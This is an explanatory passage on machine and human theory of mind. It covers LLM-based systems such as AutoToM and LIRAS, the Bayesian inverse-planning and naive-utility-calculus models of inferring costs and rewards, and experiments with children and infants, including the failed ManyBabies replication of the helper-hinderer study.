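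The last step scores each model by a measure of confidence minus a small penalty for each mental state, so the system adds a mental state only if it raises confidence enough. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses for a bouquet. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange them. The first model includes only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, because the story does not settle whether she noticed the damage. The system then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start arranging roses she knew were damaged, so her action suggests that she thinks they are fresh.

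Across five sets of questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4% alone. On the household videos, AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. The gap was much smaller on BigToM, a collection of short stories like Kavya's, where AutoToM scored 86.9%, GPT-4o 82.4%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro 86.3% on its own. The explicit model therefore helped most when there was a long series of actions to track. Zhang and colleagues also tried using a POMDP for every question, which worked well on the videos but poorly elsewhere.

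AutoToM keeps the 2017 theory's links from what a person sees to what they believe, and from what they believe and want to what they do. But instead of using a planner to calculate the best action, it uses a language model to estimate how likely the action is. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also uses language models to approximate the probability of each action given a goal and a belief. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) similarly uses a language model as it builds something with a human partner. The model predicts what the partner would do under each possible goal and compares the predictions with what the partner did.

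### Is an explicit model of the agent still needed?

The most direct test uses the food truck scenario itself. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that keeps the planner. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model, reads the instructions given to human participants and writes the scene out as a formal planning problem. It also reads the pictures, square by square. An inverse planning program then does the inference.

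Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with language models that received the same pictures and instructions. One of these was OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Besides the food trucks, they used an astronaut crossing alien terrain and several versions of the gem puzzle. The scores are correlations with people's average judgements:

| Judgements | LIRAS | o3 alone | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
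|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Gems: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Gems: keys of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

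LIRAS clearly outperforms o3 on the food trucks, but o3 matches or slightly beats it on about half of the tasks. In one maze that o3 got wrong, an agent ignored the nearest keys and headed for others. If each key worked only once, this suggested that the agent wanted one particular gem. When the instructions said that keys could open several doors, people and LIRAS judged a second gem equally likely, but the language models working alone rated only the first gem as most likely.

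The researchers also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the finished planning problem and asked it to do the inference itself. It scored 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires on the food trucks, so reading the pictures was not its only difficulty. They did not repeat this test with o3, so it is unclear whether a stronger language model would need the separate inference program. Tenenbaum, one of the paper's three senior authors, and his colleagues concluded in June 2025 that even models trained extensively for complex reasoning had difficulty with human-like social inference.

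Language models have improved quickly since the first of these comparisons. In the abstract of the published version of *AutoToM*, Zhang and colleagues still report an advantage over models that reason at length, but the lead appears to have shrunk. A summary on the website Paper Notes gives AutoToM 82.4% and OpenAI's o3-mini 73.9%, a lead of 8.5 points, compared with about 17 over GPT-4o.

A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports on a stricter test, in which a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3 out of 100. Four later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, score above 60, while people score 87.5. Those four are no longer the newest models, and scores have risen so much that it is risky to argue that language models can never do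 this unaided.

An explicit model also has advantages besides accuracy. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, object that inverse planning depends on hand-written assumptions that rarely hold outside the laboratory. They instead trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians, but gave it separate parts for beliefs and desires so that a user can change one and see what follows. For example, a user could test where a pedestrian would go if she believed her usual café was closed. When the researchers changed a pedestrian's preferences, the predicted destinations shifted toward places of the newly preferred kind. Changing a belief worked less cleanly. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, but the researchers describe the effect as complex. They also used Bayesian inverse planning as the approximate upper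 limit for their own system's accuracy, because the simulated pedestrians took nearly the shortest path to their goals, as the theory assumes.

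## Do children and infants reason about costs and rewards?

*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that, from infancy, people assume others weigh rewards against costs, and use this assumption to work out whether a goal is worth the trouble and whether someone else would find it harder to reach. Observers of the 2009 mazes didn't have to consider these questions, because the aliens were given goals and the layout alone set the cost of reaching them. Julian Jara-Ettinger developed the naïve utility calculus at MIT with Tenenbaum and two researchers who study how children learn, Hyowon Gweon and Laura Schulz.

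Suppose a woman takes an orange from a shelf instead of an apple. If both were within reach, she probably likes oranges a little better. If she had to climb to the top shelf for the orange, she must like them much better. If she takes the apple while the orange is on the top shelf, she may still prefer oranges. The same reasoning applies to favours. A short person can reasonably ask someone else to fetch the orange, but the request would seem odd from the tallest person in the room.

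In the formal version, the utility of a plan is what its outcomes give the agent minus what its actions take:

U(plan) = Σ [R(state) − C(action)]

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. Doing nothing has a utility of zero, so the agent should act only if the reward exceeds the cost. Agents misjudge utilities, so the model uses softmax choice again:

P(plan | C, R) ∝ exp(U(plan) / κ)

The noise parameter κ works as 1/β, so a low κ means that the agent reliably picks the best plan. The observer then infers costs and rewards together:

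P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

To find the likelihood, the model goes through the plans an agent with those costs and rewards might choose and adds up the chances that each would produce the observed actions.

In the 2017 model, students also weighed costs against rewards, but a step had the same cost for every student. In the naïve utility calculus, costs depend partly on the agent. A high wall is harder for everyone to climb than a low one, but some people find both harder than others do. An observer can therefore infer how able and willing someone is, as well as their goal.

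### What acting and refusing reveal

Imagine an observer who thinks that a reward could be anything from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Before the agent does anything, the observer's average estimate is 5. If the agent acts whenever the reward exceeds the cost, the estimate changes as follows:

| What the agent does | Possible rewards | New average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at a cost of 8 | 8 to 10 | 9 |
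| Acts at a cost of 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 |
| Refuses at a cost of 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuses at a cost of 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 |

An agent's choice reveals much more about what it values when it takes a costly action or refuses an easy one than when it does the opposite. This is why it hurts when a friend won't hold a door for you but not when she won't help you move a piano. We can infer costs in the same way. An agent that turns down something it values at 8 must find it very costly to get, and one that acts for a reward of 1 must find the action easy.

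Noise in the agent's choices makes these conclusions less certain. With κ = 1, an agent offered a reward of 7 for a cost of 8 will still accept 27% of the time. Seeing the agent act at a cost of 8 therefore raises the probability that the reward is above 8 from 0.20 to only 0.67, rather than to 1 as it would without noise.

### Puppets on boxes

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, tested five- and six-year-olds at a children's museum. In the first experiment, a puppet called Ernie could climb a short box easily, but a tall one left him out of breath. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, he took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box, he took the watermelon. He chose each treat once, so children could not tell which he liked more just by counting his choices. Twelve of 16 children (75%)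 said he liked the banana more. In a control version, the treats lay beside the boxes, so Ernie had nothing to climb, and only seven of 16 children (44%) picked the corresponding treat.

The groups are small, and the difference between them is not statistically reliable by itself. If children were guessing, they would get 12 or more out of 16 right about 4% of the time. Children also succeeded in three related tasks, which is stronger evidence.

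In one of these, Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers and Grover liked both equally. The children knew that only one of the puppets could climb the tall box. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, but took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. Twelve of 16 children said that Cookie Monster couldn't climb. He had passed up the treat he preferred, whereas Grover had no reason to climb for a cookie whether or not he could. In a version with clovers and daisies, where Grover had the strong preference, 13 of another 16 children picked Grover. The puppets behaved identically and neither tried the tall box, so the children could not have judged from watching one of them struggle.

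In the other two tasks, children had to set up a test of how well a puppet climbs. Suppose Cookie Monster values a cookie at 10 and a cracker at 4, and climbing the short box has a cost of 1. Climbing the tall box has a cost of 3 if he climbs well and 9 if he climbs badly. If the cookie is on the tall box and the cracker is on the short one, a good climber gets 7 from the cookie and 3 from the cracker after subtracting the cost, so he goes for the cookie. A bad climber gets 1 from the cookie and 3 from the cracker, so he takes the cracker. If the cookie is on the short box, he takes it however well he climbs, so his choice doesn't show whether he is a good climber.

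Fourteen of 16 children put the puppet's favourite treat on the tall box. They might have thought that treats belong in high places, where parents tend to keep them. So in the last experiment, the treats were already in place, and the children chose which of two puppets to send in. Twelve of 16 sent the puppet whose favourite treat was on the tall box.

In all these games, the experimenter told the children about either the costs or the preferences, and they had to infer or use the other. The experiments do not show whether children can infer both at once, or whether they can reason about finer differences than "likes it more" and "cannot climb".

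### Yuck, and a refusal to help

People can also be wrong about their own rewards. *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports seven experiments with four- and five-year-olds. In one, two puppets both chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one of them said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that this puppet was the one who had never come across the fruits before. They could also predict who would say "yuck" from knowing which puppet was ignorant. Unlike the student looking for a food truck, the puppets could see what was on offer, and the mistake was about how much the puppet would enjoy the fruit it chose.

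Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) describe experiments on how still younger children assign blame. Two-year-olds watched two puppets make a toy play music. One succeeded on the first try and the other needed several. The toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet and also thought he was nicer. After both puppets refused to help a parent who wanted the toy to play, the toddlers still preferred to play with the more competent puppet but judged the less competent one nicer.

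Without the refusal, the toddlers thought the competent puppet was nicer, so a general sympathy for the puppet who struggled would not produce this result. The difference fits the third and fourth rows of the table. Helping would have taken the competent puppet almost no effort, so his refusal suggests that he didn't care.

### What ten-month-olds expect

If babies share this reasoning, it cannot depend on language or on much experience of effort. The infant studies described earlier showed that babies expect an agent to take a sensible route. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) tested whether babies also distinguish degrees of efficiency. Twenty six-month-olds watched a red ball jump over barriers of various heights, always just high enough to clear them. When the barrier was then much lower than any they had seen, the infants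 looked for an average of 16.2 seconds if the ball still jumped high and 11.4 seconds if it jumped low, although the high jump was more familiar. An expectation that agents go straight to their goals could not explain this difference, because both jumps were curved. In a later experiment, infants expected efficient jumps even from a ball that had previously jumped high for no reason.

That shows an expectation about costs but involves no inference about rewards. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested that inference. Its senior authors were Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who studies infants' earliest knowledge. In the first experiment, a cartoon circle wanted to join one of two characters, a square or a triangle, and a barrier dropped in its way. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the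 square but refused a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle but refused a tall one.

If the three barriers cost 2, 5 and 9, then the square is worth between 2 and 5 to the circle, and the triangle between 5 and 9. An observer who reasons this way should expect the circle to prefer the triangle, even though it approached and refused each character equally often. In the test, the circle started on flat ground midway between the two. Infants who expected it to choose the triangle should have looked longer when it went to the square. Two further experiments used ramps and gaps instead of barriers.

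| What made the action costly | Infants | Looking time: agent picks the lower-value character | Looking time: agent picks the higher-value character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Width of a gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The differences are significant, but not by much (two-tailed p = 0.019, 0.031 and 0.036). They are more convincing together (p < 0.001 for all 80 infants), and the researchers had fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance. But they did not predict a direction for the first experiment, because they were unsure whether infants would look longer or shorter at the surprising choice, so only the second and third experiments tested a specific prediction.

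### Could a simpler cue explain it?

The 2016 paper takes seriously the possibility that infants have no idea of cost and just expect short paths. It cites a study in which infants watched an adult light up a toy with her head. Infants copied her more often if her hands had been free, presumably because she had passed up an easier method only in that case. The two cases don't differ in path length. But the paper also calls for experiments that would test path length, straightness, time and energy against one another.

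Liu and Spelke's jumps don't show whether infants respond to an action's cost or just to its length, since the higher jump was also longer. The three experiments with ten-month-olds provide stronger evidence. A higher barrier requires a longer and faster jump, so the researchers designed ramps to control for distance and speed. The steeper ramps still took the agent higher, so the researchers also used gaps, which the agent crossed in jumps of equal height and duration. None of these features alone can explain all three results.

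Infants might still have used a different cue each time, or a rough rule that a bigger barrier, slope or gap means a better goal. Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones that used only costs, only rewards or particular visible cues, and only the full model explained both their results and several earlier findings. The rough rule is harder to dismiss, but it already links the difficulty of an action to the value of its goal, which is most of what proponents of the utility calculus attribute to infants.

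Danger can be tested separately from distance, because a deeper drop need not lengthen the path across it. In *Dangerous Ground* (2022), one-year-olds watched agents risk falls from different heights, though no agent ever fell. They expected the agent to choose the safer action, and they inferred how much it valued a goal from the danger it faced to reach it. This suggests another explanation for the gap experiment with ten-month-olds, who had first seen a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. They may have thought the wide gap was risky rather than tiring. Risk and effort are both costs, but if the infants were responding to risk, the experiment is weaker evidence that they reason about effort.

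Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants think of cost as felt effort or as physical force, and how they get the idea. Ten-month-olds can't jump over barriers, but they have lifted their arms, kept their balance and watched other people move.

### The helpers that failed to replicate

Much of the 2016 paper reinterprets other researchers' findings. For example, when someone takes three toy frogs from a box that is mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer that she likes frogs, but they don't infer this if frogs are common. According to the utility calculus, rare toys take more effort to find, so taking them reveals a preference.

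The most famous of the reinterpreted findings comes from a 2007 study of morality, in which Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped a climber up a hill to one who pushed the climber back down. Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues argue that both characters chose to exert effort, so they must have found helping or hindering rewarding. They suggest that infants may already understand that one agent's utility can include another's.

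The ManyBabies collaboration repeated the hill experiment with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) analyzes the choices of 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Among infants who saw the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

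The result undermines the claim that infants in their first year evaluate others by how they affect someone else's utility. ManyBabies did not directly test whether infants understand what the characters want, since a baby could recognise a helper without preferring to reach for it. It also did not repeat the other studies that the 2016 paper cites, in which infants took account of the helper's intentions or knowledge. Those studies also rely on infants' preferences for helpers, so they need to be replicated too.

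The other evidence does not depend on the hill experiments. The experiments with six- and ten-month-olds measured expectations about a single agent's choices, and those with older children were about preferences, ability and ignorance. The two-year-olds did make a social judgement, but it was about refusals to help, and at a later age. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) adds evidence that toddlers consider how hard the task is for the person being helped. Even so, as *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) points out, most research has been on what children conclude from an act of help, and little has been on how they recognise one.

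### Adults who infer both at once

Adults can give numerical ratings, which allow a closer test of the formulas. In a task illustrated in the 2016 paper, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and may pick up an orange package, a white package or neither. In one example, the agent's route suggests that the blue terrain is easier for it than the pink, and that it values the white package more than the orange one. The observer is told neither the costs nor the rewards, so has to infer a combination that explains the whole route. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* (2015) reports that this model fitted people's judgements better than models that infer only a goal.

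The fuller version, published in 2020 as *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding*, separates desires, goals and intentions so it can handle several objects and several trips. *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) shows why the separation matters. Someone who wants breakfast may cook or go to a café, so her desire can lead to several intentions, each a sequence of goals, and she chooses among them by utility.

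In the experiment, 33 adults saw 19 drawings of an agent's trips to one or more of three places, and rated three possible desires for each. One agent went to A and then C, which were equally close to its starting point. It may have wanted to visit both in any order, or A first and then C. An agent with no preference about the order would start with A half the time, while one that wanted to visit A first would always start there. If the two desires were equally likely beforehand, the ordered desire is twice as likely as the other after one trip, and four times as likely after a second identical trip. People were also more confident that the agent cared about the order after two trips than after one.

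The model's predictions correlated at 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with 0.80 for an alternative model that favoured simple desires but left out how likely each was to produce the trip. The 95% interval for this advantage excludes zero but is wide, from 0.009 to 0.18. The researchers chose the three desires on offer from those the model ranked highest, so participants could not suggest one that the model had missed.

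In *Human Mentalizing as Rational Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhang, Howes and Jokinen study how people handle the remaining uncertainty. In one experiment, people inferred an agent's preference and cost jointly. In another, they predicted what the agent would do in a new environment, and a third experiment tested how several observations reduce the uncertainty. Prediction is a useful addition because different pairs of cost and reward can fit the same past action but lead to different choices later.

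### One action, many explanations

Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies enough to make a hard jump worthwhile, or she may find walls so easy that a mediocre cookie will do. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2014) use this example to show that an action reveals only that the reward exceeds the cost. A cookie worth 9 behind a wall that costs 8 has the same utility as a cookie worth 2 behind a wall that costs 1, so the softmax rule makes the jump equally likely in both cases. But if someone moves the cookie to the near side of the wall and leaves a cracker worth 3 on the far side, Sally will probably take the cookie in the first case and is equally likely to choose either treat in the second.

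More observations help, as when Sally refuses a taller wall, but some ambiguities remain however many there are. If every reward and cost is ten times as large and κ is too, all the probabilities stay the same, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish strong desires pursued carelessly from weak ones pursued with care. The ambiguity is greater if agents need not be rational at all. An agent who always picked the worst option, but whose likes and dislikes were the reverse of Sally's, would do exactly what she does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and concluded that choosing the simplest explanation would not solve the problem.

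Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) also discuss the ambiguity that arises because an action can itself be rewarding and an outcome costly. They suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and abandon this prior only when it fails. If a woman runs round a park for an hour and stops where she began, she has gained nothing by changing location, so onlookers conclude that she enjoys running or wants to keep fit. This account is plausible, but the researchers assume it in the 2016 paper. Their puppet experiments do not test it, because the experimenter told the children that the tall box was hard to climb.

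Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors also answer that the calculus, like the 2009 model, describes what observers expect of agents. To predict what onlookers will conclude about Sally's preferences, a psychologist needs only the assumptions they make about her rationality. Those assumptions have to be right only if the goal is to infer her true preferences. The researchers acknowledge that utility theory fails to predict many real economic choices. They speculate that early economists built the theory by formalizing common sense, which would explain why a model of children's ideas looks so much like it.

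They also suggest where common sense might go wrong. When a friend fails to do a small favour, people may conclude that she didn't care enough, because the cost seemed low. But she may have meant to help and planned badly, or the favour may have cost her more than they realised.
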